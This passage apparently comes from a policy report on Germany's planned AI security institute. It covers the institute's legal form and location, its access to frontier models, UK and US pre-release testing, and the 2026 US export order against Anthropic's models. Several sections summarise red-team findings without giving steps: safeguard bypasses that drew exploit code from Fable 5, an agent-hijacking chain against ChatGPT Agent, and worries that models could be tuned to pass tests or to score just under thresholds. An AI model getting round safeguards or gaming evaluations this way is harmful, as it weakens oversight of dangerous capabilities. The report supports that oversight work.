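A GmbH also leaves open how independent the institute would be. As the only shareholder, the government would appoint the director, and it would have the power to give instructions and broad rights to information. These powers would keep the institute accountable, but a minister could also use them to discourage an unwelcome report. Wählisch wants the institute to have stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings, citing how the Trump administration renamed and redirected the US institute in 2025.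 The company's articles of association or the new law could protect both.

France avoided some of these problems by not creating a new legal body. Its institute, INESIA, brings together four existing organisations, much as the German nucleus brings together two. Germany could keep this arrangement, but the institute would stay tied to two enforcement agencies and, unless parliament made an exception, to ordinary public-sector pay. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the permanent legal structure.

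The location is also temporary. The government reportedly chose Berlin for the first phase to keep the institute close to the ministries it advises. Saarbrücken and Munich had campaigned for it, and individual members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, had backed Dresden and Darmstadt. Anke Rehlinger, who leads the state of Saarland, offered to cover the rent for a while if the institute came to Saarbrücken. Saarland has said it will try again in the second phase. Pralle and colleagues think Berlin is the better permanent location too, because the institute will often have to brief several ministries at short notice and may have to discuss classified material. Recruiting is probably also easier there.

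### What access Germany has

The clearest evidence on the BSI's access dates from spring 2026. On 11 April the agency was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not tested the model. Politico then asked eight European cybersecurity authorities about their access, and only the BSI had been in touch with the company. That contact had not gone beyond talks, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. Politico found direct access in Europe only at Britain's institute.

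Nothing published since then shows that the BSI has received Mythos or one of its successors, though it may have done so without announcing it. For example, the BSI could be among the many organisations in Anthropic's Glasswing programme that the company has not named. Membership would give it use access, but not necessarily the access testers need.

DE-AISI has no public testing agreement with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, all of which have worked with UK AISI. The closest thing to a public commitment is an entry OpenAI made in the Bundestag's lobbying register on 5 August. OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026) states that the company supports creating a German institute and is contributing its experience from other countries. This suggests that OpenAI would be willing to talk, but the entry describes lobbying and does not promise access to a model.

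Some German companies have more documented access than the German government. On 12 May OpenAI announced that it was giving Deutsche Telekom, the investment firm Scalable Capital and dozens of other European companies its latest models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, to strengthen their own defences (Sandle, *OpenAI gives European companies access to its latest models to bolster resilience*). A company with this access may learn a lot about what the model can do against its own network, but it has no duty to test the model's safeguards or report to the German government.

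The EU also has access that Germany is not publicly known to have. On 10 September a European Commission spokesperson said that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also received GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman (2026), *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA could presumably share some of what it learns with the BSI, but neither has published an arrangement for giving German testers the models themselves.

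There is also no public statement in which a German minister asks a developer, or the US government, to let DE-AISI test a model before release. Wildberger said in June that the institute should test models like Mythos quickly, but he was describing its purpose and did not publicly ask a company to hand one over. Nagel and Theurer did call for access, but they are central bankers and were speaking mainly about banks and other institutions that needed the technology. Ministers may have asked privately, since that is how companies and governments usually negotiate access.

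The opposition Greens (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen) have at least raised in parliament the risk that Washington might interfere. *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*, their Bundestag motion on AI and digital sovereignty, cites the US administration's action in June 2026 over the use of Anthropic's newest models. The motion treats dependence on American AI as a problem for the whole economy, with testing a small part of that problem.

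DE-AISI can do useful work without anyone's permission. It can download open-weight models, the best of which are only a few months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. It can also test released closed models as a paying customer, within the limits of their safeguards and terms of use. This would give the government its own rough picture of what frontier models could do half a year earlier. Staff would also get practice before they handle anything more dangerous.

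Good work on open models might also help a German institute get access to closed ones. Bitkom believes that developers voluntarily share unreleased models with UK AISI because they benefit from its expertise, so a German institute would have to earn access through its own expertise. That is plausible, but Britain's difficulties in September 2026 suggest that expertise is not enough when the US government objects.

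### What Britain and France can pass on

Germany's other option is to learn from institutes that already have access. It has public partnerships with France and Britain, but neither is known to include sharing models.

France and Germany signed their agreement in July 2026 at the Franco-German Council of Ministers, a regular meeting of the two cabinets. Under it, INESIA and DE-AISI will cooperate with each other and with the two countries' ministries, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. The public summary of the deal does not specify whether they will exchange models, test results or only methods. France may have had little access to share, since Politico found only Britain with direct access to Mythos that spring.

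Germany and Britain have issued a joint statement that, like Germany's statements with France, points towards a place for DE-AISI in the international network of institutes. By early August the German nucleus was in contact with Britain, France and the EU AI Office. On 23 September Konstantin Sietzy, a deputy director from UK AISI's research unit, joined senior officials from the BSI and the network agency on a panel in Berlin, AI & Data Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026). Despite these contacts, no public account describes Britain giving Germany a model or confidential results.

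Methods are the easiest thing for Britain to share. UK AISI could, without revealing a developer's secrets, teach German colleagues most of what it knows about building cyber ranges, catching cheating and containing agents. This could save a new institute months of work and perhaps help it avoid repeating the July accident.

Results are harder to share. Anyone can read what UK AISI publishes, as the German industry association did before writing its letter in May. But the institute often shares its most sensitive findings, such as a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards, only with the developer until the developer has fixed the problem. Britain would probably need the developer's agreement to send these findings to the German government, and they would be less useful as a warning by the time the details were safe to publish.

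Sharing the model itself would be harder still. UK AISI has access because developers chose to trust it, and a developer might withdraw that trust if British officials let another government use its access. Britain and the United States agreed to share access in 2024, but the companies involved were American. Germany would be a second foreign government, and any American restriction on foreign nationals could apply to its testers too.

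Even generous sharing of British test results would leave some German questions unanswered. British testers choose targets with British needs in mind and may not test a model against the control systems in German factories or the software German local authorities use. DE-AISI could run those tests itself if it had the model, but with only a British report it would have to guess how far the results applied.

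Pralle and colleagues conclude that until Germany builds its own capacity, its ability to anticipate these risks depends substantially on what foreign institutes are willing to share. It also depends on which models developers submit to those institutes. Anthropic declined to submit a new model to UK AISI in September 2026, so there were no British pre-release findings for Germany to request.

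## Why do developers grant or refuse access?

Developers have let British officials test unreleased models since at least early 2024, although no British law requires it. They cooperate mainly because skilled government testers find faults that the developers' own staff have missed. They withhold access because testing takes up engineers' time, may slow a launch, exposes secrets and can produce findings they would rather not see published.

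### What a developer gains

In July 2025 a team at CAISI, the US institute, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The team found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could have controlled the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had used early access to learn how the system was built, but it attacked the released version, so the flaws had already reached customers.

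That summer UK AISI also tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with software fixes and to others with further training of its classifiers. The testers had help that no real attacker would get, including details of the safeguards and an exemption from account bans. A criminal would have struggled to find some of these faults without that help, but OpenAI still learned of them from people who wanted them fixed.

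Governments also have knowledge that a company cannot easily get. Much of what makes nuclear information dangerous is secret, so a developer may not know which questions its model should refuse. Anthropic worked with the US nuclear security agency to build a classifier that detects nuclear misuse, and now runs it on conversations with Claude.

In that case the government was Anthropic's own, but a foreign institute has to be more careful about what it reveals to an American company. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes an early arrangement under which British testers kept classified information out of models running on company servers. They could ask about a harmless virus that required the same skills as a dangerous one, and still use their classified knowledge to choose the questions.

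Outside testing also improves a company's reputation. Anthropic lists UK AISI, CAISI and METR among its outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for working with a range of external testers. The government's goodwill is harder to measure, but a company that wants government contracts or a say in policy has reason to cooperate. Some companies probably also hope that cooperation will make regulation less likely.

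### What it costs

Deep testing requires a lot of work from the developer. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI and met its team about once a week. Anthropic kept daily channels open to government testers during critical phases. The engineers who know the safeguards well enough to help are probably busy preparing the launch.

Companies worry about delay too. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the British institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to the summary *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. Even two weeks can feel long when a competitor is about to launch.

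In 2023 Britain asked the companies for their models' weights, and they refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also feared that other governments, including undemocratic ones, would demand the same. British officials soon realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted that making it had been a mistake. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed the weights in future.

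The British side also wanted to keep its tests secret, because company employees who could watch them might adjust a model to pass. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the institute's tests on their servers or to require individual testers to identify themselves.

Unwelcome findings can embarrass a developer and create engineering work. Joint British and American tests in 2024 found that users could "routinely" circumvent the safeguards of a version of Claude. Anthropic later restructured its safeguards, which must have taken more work than a quick repair.

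### What companies promised, and what they did

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic first agreed to pre-release testing at a meeting in Downing Street in May 2023. The next month Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that they would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, a phrase the government and the companies had negotiated without settling what access it meant.

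In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more joined in September. They promised, among other things, to make sure their products were safe before public release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the current frontier. A company could therefore release a slightly weaker model without breaking them.

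By spring 2024 the British arrangement seemed to be failing. Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 without British testing, and its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #34*, which summarised the report, Meta argued that as an American company it should only have to follow American rules. Most of these arrangements were confidential, so Politico may not have known about every case of access.

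The record had improved by January 2025, when UK AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch. The 16 included o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini Ultra. Two people familiar with the Gemini Ultra test told TIME that it had found no significant new risks.

Companies have often been slow to keep the pledges they made at Seoul in May 2024. By late 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai), had not published the safety frameworks they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But the pledges are mostly about assessing risks and publishing the results, and a company that publishes nothing can still let a government test its model.

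The best-known complaint concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released it in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google said it was meeting its commitments and that UK AISI was among the model's testers. In its statement, Google did not say whether the institute had tested the model before release. The lawmakers were reasonable to complain about openness, but their case that Google clearly broke the pledge is weaker, because the pledge to "publicly report" set no deadline.

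Other companies also published little. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as sparse as Google's, and OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests.

Access in 2025 and 2026 varied by company. OpenAI and Anthropic gave both the British and American institutes deep and continuing access, at least until September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain and the White House asked developers to hold back new models. Google DeepMind gave UK AISI access to Gemini 3 before release, according to a parliamentary question recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The questioner also asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models, but the minister would not say.

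In 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* did not name Meta among the companies. It is less clear what xAI agreed with Britain. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI would all submit models to both the US and British institutes, but the US announcement covered only CAISI. Two months earlier a British minister had declined to discuss any assessment of Grok.

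No leading Chinese developer is publicly known to have given a Western institute a model before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety survey, although Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) did. Western institutes can still test Chinese open-weight models after release, but that is too late to change safeguards before launch.

Access therefore depends partly on which company is ahead. Britain has benefited because the companies most willing to work with it have also built many of the strongest models. If xAI or DeepSeek took the lead, UK AISI might have access to far fewer of them.

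Companies can also change their promises. Reviewers for the 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk, which may have influenced their grades. Promises to pause are at least as important as promises to share models, and nothing stopped the companies from rewriting them.

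### Why a new institute has less to offer

A developer that already works with two good institutes gains less from a third. If each institute independently finds half of a model's serious faults, the second adds a quarter of the total and the third an eighth. The developer's engineers still have to attend every institute's meetings, and each new team is another possible source of leaks.

Real institutes may overlap even more than this, because several use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. But a team with unusual expertise might find something all the others would miss.

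Developers also have reasons to favour their existing partners. OpenAI says that continuing collaborations can be more valuable than one-off pre-launch tests. A team that has studied a company's safeguards for a year also needs less explanation. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's principal relationship was with the US institute. OpenAI wants the US federal government, rather than American states, to lead frontier testing because it has expertise, resources and access that "no state can fully replicate". The same reasoning would apply to many small foreign institutes, but OpenAI's support for a German institute suggests that it sees some value in having more institutes.

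Money helps an institute get access, though it may not be essential. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counted seven institutes founded after Britain's and called Britain's the only well-resourced one. In early 2025, the British institute's budget was around ten times that of the American one. Yet the American institute now has agreements with five major developers. These companies have obvious reasons to cooperate with their home government, an advantage a German institute does not have.

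Germany would have to offer something else, and its best chance is probably a rare skill, such as testing whether a model can attack the control systems used in German factories. A secure facility where officials could test a model with classified material would also be useful, but the developer would have to trust Germany with a copy of the model.

A large market might also help a government get access, since a company that hopes to sell to German hospitals and ministries may value a good report from the German government. But Britain is also a large market, and that did not persuade Meta to cooperate with it in 2024.

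DE-AISI must also reassure developers that it will not pass their confidential information to the regulators it works inside. Pralle and colleagues suggest that it could share only general findings with the BSI and the network agency, leaving out details about individual developers.

Even Britain cannot rely on its head start. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. It recommends that UK AISI develop other strengths, such as helping British testing companies meet high standards, so that its value does not depend only on early access.

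### Does dependence soften criticism?

Wählisch's concern that dependence discourages criticism has some support from inside UK AISI. Irving told TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs", and said this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. By September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were building "cosier relationships" with their testers, according to *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025).

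UK AISI also has two jobs that can conflict. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with developers as both informing governments about risks and helping companies secure their systems. Keeping findings confidential, as a consultant would, suits the second job better than the first. Security on Screen's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that the two companies also support the institute's Alignment Project. They are not paying for their own tests, but their support gives the institute another reason to stay on good terms with them.

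There is good evidence that UK AISI can publish criticism and keep its access. After the 2024 finding that users could routinely get round Claude's safeguards, Anthropic later gave British and American testers internal documents and models with no safeguards. UK AISI also named Mythos 5 in its report on the July 2026 incident. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 soon afterwards, but the timing alone does not show that the report was the reason. Washington reversed its request to developers in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

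These cases do not settle the matter, because most of the criticism was fairly easy for companies to accept. UK AISI found weaknesses in every developer's safeguards, and the companies could say they had fixed many of them. A harder test would be for the institute to publish, against a developer's wishes, a finding that its model was too dangerous to release. It does not appear to have done so, though it may have reached such a conclusion and kept it private.

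The clearest documented effect of the institute's dependence on developers is that it asks for less. Officials gave up on getting the weights partly because they thought it more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to press the request and risk losing all access. There is no comparable evidence that they changed a finding. Outsiders could check this more easily if developers named, for every release, the government agencies that had tested the model and the dates of the tests, as lawmakers have demanded of Google. They could then see which tests had led to no published result and ask why.

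## How can the US government stop a foreign government from getting a model?

The US government can stop an American developer from giving a model to a foreign government by issuing a legal order or by asking the developer to hold the model back. In June 2026 it issued an order to Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI. Nothing on the public record suggests that officials were targeting foreign safety institutes, but either measure could have kept an institute from getting a new model. A home government that can block foreign access by either means has a *veto*.

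### What Washington sees for itself

Few governments know as much about unreleased models as the US government, which tests them through CAISI under agreements with five developers. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. CAISI announced the other three on 5 May 2026.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some covered models that were still unreleased. The total seems to include tests done after release, and several evaluations may be of the same model, so CAISI has probably tested far fewer than 40 models before release.

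The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from across the government can take part. A weapons expert there can presumably ask a model questions that nobody at the company has clearance to read.

The announcement gives CAISI no say over which other governments a developer works with. Any veto has to come from somewhere else.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced the original Mythos. An earlier outline had asked developers for 90 days of early access, and the administration abandoned a stricter draft two weeks before the signing because of industry complaints (Defense One, 2026). The final order set the early access period at up to 30 days.

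*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) leaves most of the detail to a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. These agencies were to write a classified test of models' cyber skills, which the director of the NSA would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently not qualify.

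The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model before everyone else.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". Defense One and several other outlets described them as coming before public release. The difference matters much more to a foreign institute than to the public. A developer that follows the framework gives the model to the US government first, to the trusted partners up to a month later, and only then to the public. If Britain's institute counts as a trusted partner, American officials help to choose it, and it may start a month behind them. If it doesn't count, the order makes no provision for it, since the text never mentions foreign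 governments as possible recipients.

The part of the order on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use this part of the order as their authority for such a requirement. Defense One read the disclaimer more broadly than its wording supports, as a ban on agencies imposing one at all. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, which include the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

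### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's cyber defence programme. The US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

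Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past those safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The administration seems to have made a request first. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). An unnamed official told Axios much the same, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic did not mention a request in its statement.

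Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter, and Bloomberg published the text four days later.

Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which it uses to tell a single company, privately, that a particular export now needs a licence. The department can do this without consulting the public. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that it hadn't consulted other departments in this case either. He explained that such letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that ordinary licence applications do (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce alone can therefore cut off every foreign user of a model within a day.

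The licence requirement covered sending the model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. Anthropic risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter.

A "foreign person" here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. A foreign institute therefore could not have avoided the order by having an American employee run its tests.

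Commerce cited two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other provision, in the department's own export regulations, concerns exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the second choice odd. That provision applies to specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered nationals of every country, allies included, and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

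### Why Americans lost access too

Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off only foreigners, but the order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. These included Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to fix the fault.

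Business customers made the problem harder. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, companies build these models into internal tools and automated agents. A request from an American company's account might come from a programmer in Bangalore. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

Transformer argued that officials knew this would happen and used export law to take the model off the market entirely. The unnamed official's comment to Axios that the model should stay "locked down" until the government's own security was stronger fits that reading, but one anonymous remark is weak evidence of what the Commerce Department intended. Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for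 Anthropic.

The Commerce Department could easily have identified Britain's AI Security Institute and licensed it by name on the first day, so the difficulty of checking nationality does not explain why allied institutes had to lose access. A future order could make that exception with little effort. It could just as easily block only foreign governments, and then no American customer would notice or complain.

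### Was the danger real?

Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". But in Anthropic's later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, most of which anyone could use, so others could check much of what it said.

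The government's evidence is harder to judge because officials have not published it. Kessler told the committee that the decision came from "our evaluation of the risks" and not from a phone call, and that CAISI does such assessments for the department. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought better of the safeguards than the order suggests, though they may still have worried about the particular bypass.

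### How the order ended

The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations without a licence. Anthropic said the organisations were American. The letter, which Reddie quotes, also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic from the licence requirement. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

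Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocked harmless requests more often. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including looking for security risks and dealing with them, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. Anthropic also announced that it would give US agencies expanded early access to important models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff, and provide computing power for their tests. It described these commitments as partly a continuation of existing work, but the US government still had better access after the dispute than before.

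Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. On 30 June, after the controls had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on when to admit more Glasswing partners, including international ones. No published legal rule required it to do so. UK AISI was using Mythos 5 by late July, but ENISA did not get it until around September.

### Can using a model count as exporting it?

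Export law mostly covers things that move, such as a machine, a blueprint or a file. When a British tester uses Claude over the internet, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only text crosses the border. To control that use, the government has to show that something in the exchange counts as an export. Rozenshtein considers whether the weights, the model's answers or access to the running model could qualify.

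Model weights are the easiest thing to block under export law, because a copy of them is the technology itself. If Germany asked a developer for a copy to run in its own secure building, the US government could very plausibly use export law to stop the transfer. But weights are not currently on the regular control list. A Biden-era rule would have added the weights of advanced models, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, so officials would probably have to write to each developer, as they did to Anthropic.

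A model's answer might count as an export if it contained information needed to develop or use something the rules already cover, such as certain equipment for cyberattacks. That would give the government a reason to control particular answers, but the June letter named the two models and did not specify which of their answers were dangerous. The argument would also be a weak reason to cut off someone who used Fable 5 for a harmless task such as translating recipes.

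Most of the legal dispute is about access. Under the regulations' "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Harvard essay argues that answering a prompt releases nothing, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS itself explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

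The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through *distillation*, which means collecting a very large number of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. The essay answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. This is a good argument, but it weakens if distilling a model turns out to be much easier than reconstructing source code. The distillation objection also matters little for a government institute, which could promise not to distil a model and would have a lot to lose by breaking the promise.

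Another exception covers software that is already widely available. According to the essay, Anthropic might have relied on it, and Fable 5 seems a reasonable fit because it was on general sale. The exception would not help an institute seeking early access, since an unreleased model is not widely available.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein treats the vote as a sign that existing law may not cover such use. If the bill became law, a US veto over foreign testing would have a much firmer legal basis.

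Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order and before its text was public, found the legal authority plausible. The Harvard essay, published later, called it "novel and uncertain". The two views are compatible, since a plausible theory can still lose in court. An American company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, almost certainly before a court could rule on the legal authority.

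The legal uncertainty helps the government in the short term. A company that believes an order is unlawful still has to obey it or risk prosecution, and a lawsuit can last longer than a model stays at the frontier. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but complied within hours.

The US government's legal case for blocking access also depends on what a foreign institute asks for, and is likely to be stronger for deeper access. If the institute only sends prompts to a hosted model, even one without safeguards, the government has to rely on the disputed theory about access. If the developer also sends documents on how it trained the model or designed its safeguards, those look much more like the technical information that export law has long covered.

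### The request to limit GPT-5.6

While the order to Anthropic was still in force, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI publicly confirmed on 26 June that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and wrote that it did not think "this kind of government access process" should become the long-term default. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its restriction voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

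An unnamed source told Axios that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch.

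Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI's statement says only that it had shared their participation with the government, which might mean that it sent officials a list. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in an internal memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder, which cited a report in The Information. If the memo is accurate, officials could have kept any foreign institute off the list without giving a reason.

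CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that GPT-5.6 would be generally available on 9 July, after 13 days of restricted access. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light". Axios added a White House official's denial to its story, *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted".

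A request can be harder for a foreign government to deal with than an order. After the June order, lawyers could read the letter, dispute the provisions it cited and go to court. A request may leave nothing to challenge, and a foreign institute that doesn't receive a model may hear only that the company has decided to wait. In September 2026 the White House made such a request, asking developers to hold new models back from Britain's institute.

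### Gold Eagle and the choice of partners

The June executive order also created a software vulnerability clearinghouse, now known as Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it, with help from the NSA and CISA. Its job under the order is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and get fixes to the organisations that need them. Companies take part voluntarily, and Anthropic promised to join in its June commitments.

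Gold Eagle has reportedly also begun approving the partners who may receive a restricted model early. The order does not give it this role. Under a different section of the order, developers and the government are supposed to select trusted partners together.

The two jobs fit together in practice, because the organisations that most need early access are often the ones with important software to repair. But an arrangement like this would favour American networks. A German agency that wanted a model to protect hospitals in Hamburg would be asking a body whose purpose is to protect US infrastructure. An institute that only wanted to test the model would have even less to offer that body.

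### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, they reportedly finished in early August, but the administration declined to publish the result. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, also reported that many details of the process remained confidential.

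The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two articles are not independent criticisms, but the gaps they describe are real.

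The September request is weak evidence that the framework didn't already ban developers from sharing new models with foreign institutes, because the White House would have had less reason to make the request if it did. But officials might have been using the request to apply a secret rule. Their reversal in October doesn't settle the matter, because they could have changed such a rule or just changed their minds.

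Some of the secrecy is justified, because developers could use a published test of hacking skills to train models to score just below the threshold. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or general capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. The British and German governments could also use a public screen to see which upcoming models might be held up. The US has less reason to hide a rule on foreign governments' access, because publishing it would not reveal how the tests work.

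The newer measures do not appear to fill this gap. On 29 September several companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of the companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The steps announced so far concern how companies supervise themselves, and none sets a rule on testing by foreign governments.

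### Is this a licensing system?

Critics have called the arrangement "de facto licensing", meaning that developers need the government's permission to release a model even though no law requires it. Transformer made the charge within days of the June order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, treats the handling of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation of the same charge, which its author had made even earlier, when Trump signed the executive order. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argued in August that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did.

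The administration rejects this. The White House official who denied giving OpenAI a green light said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", and that any testing or meetings were voluntary. The official pointed to the disclaimer in the June order.

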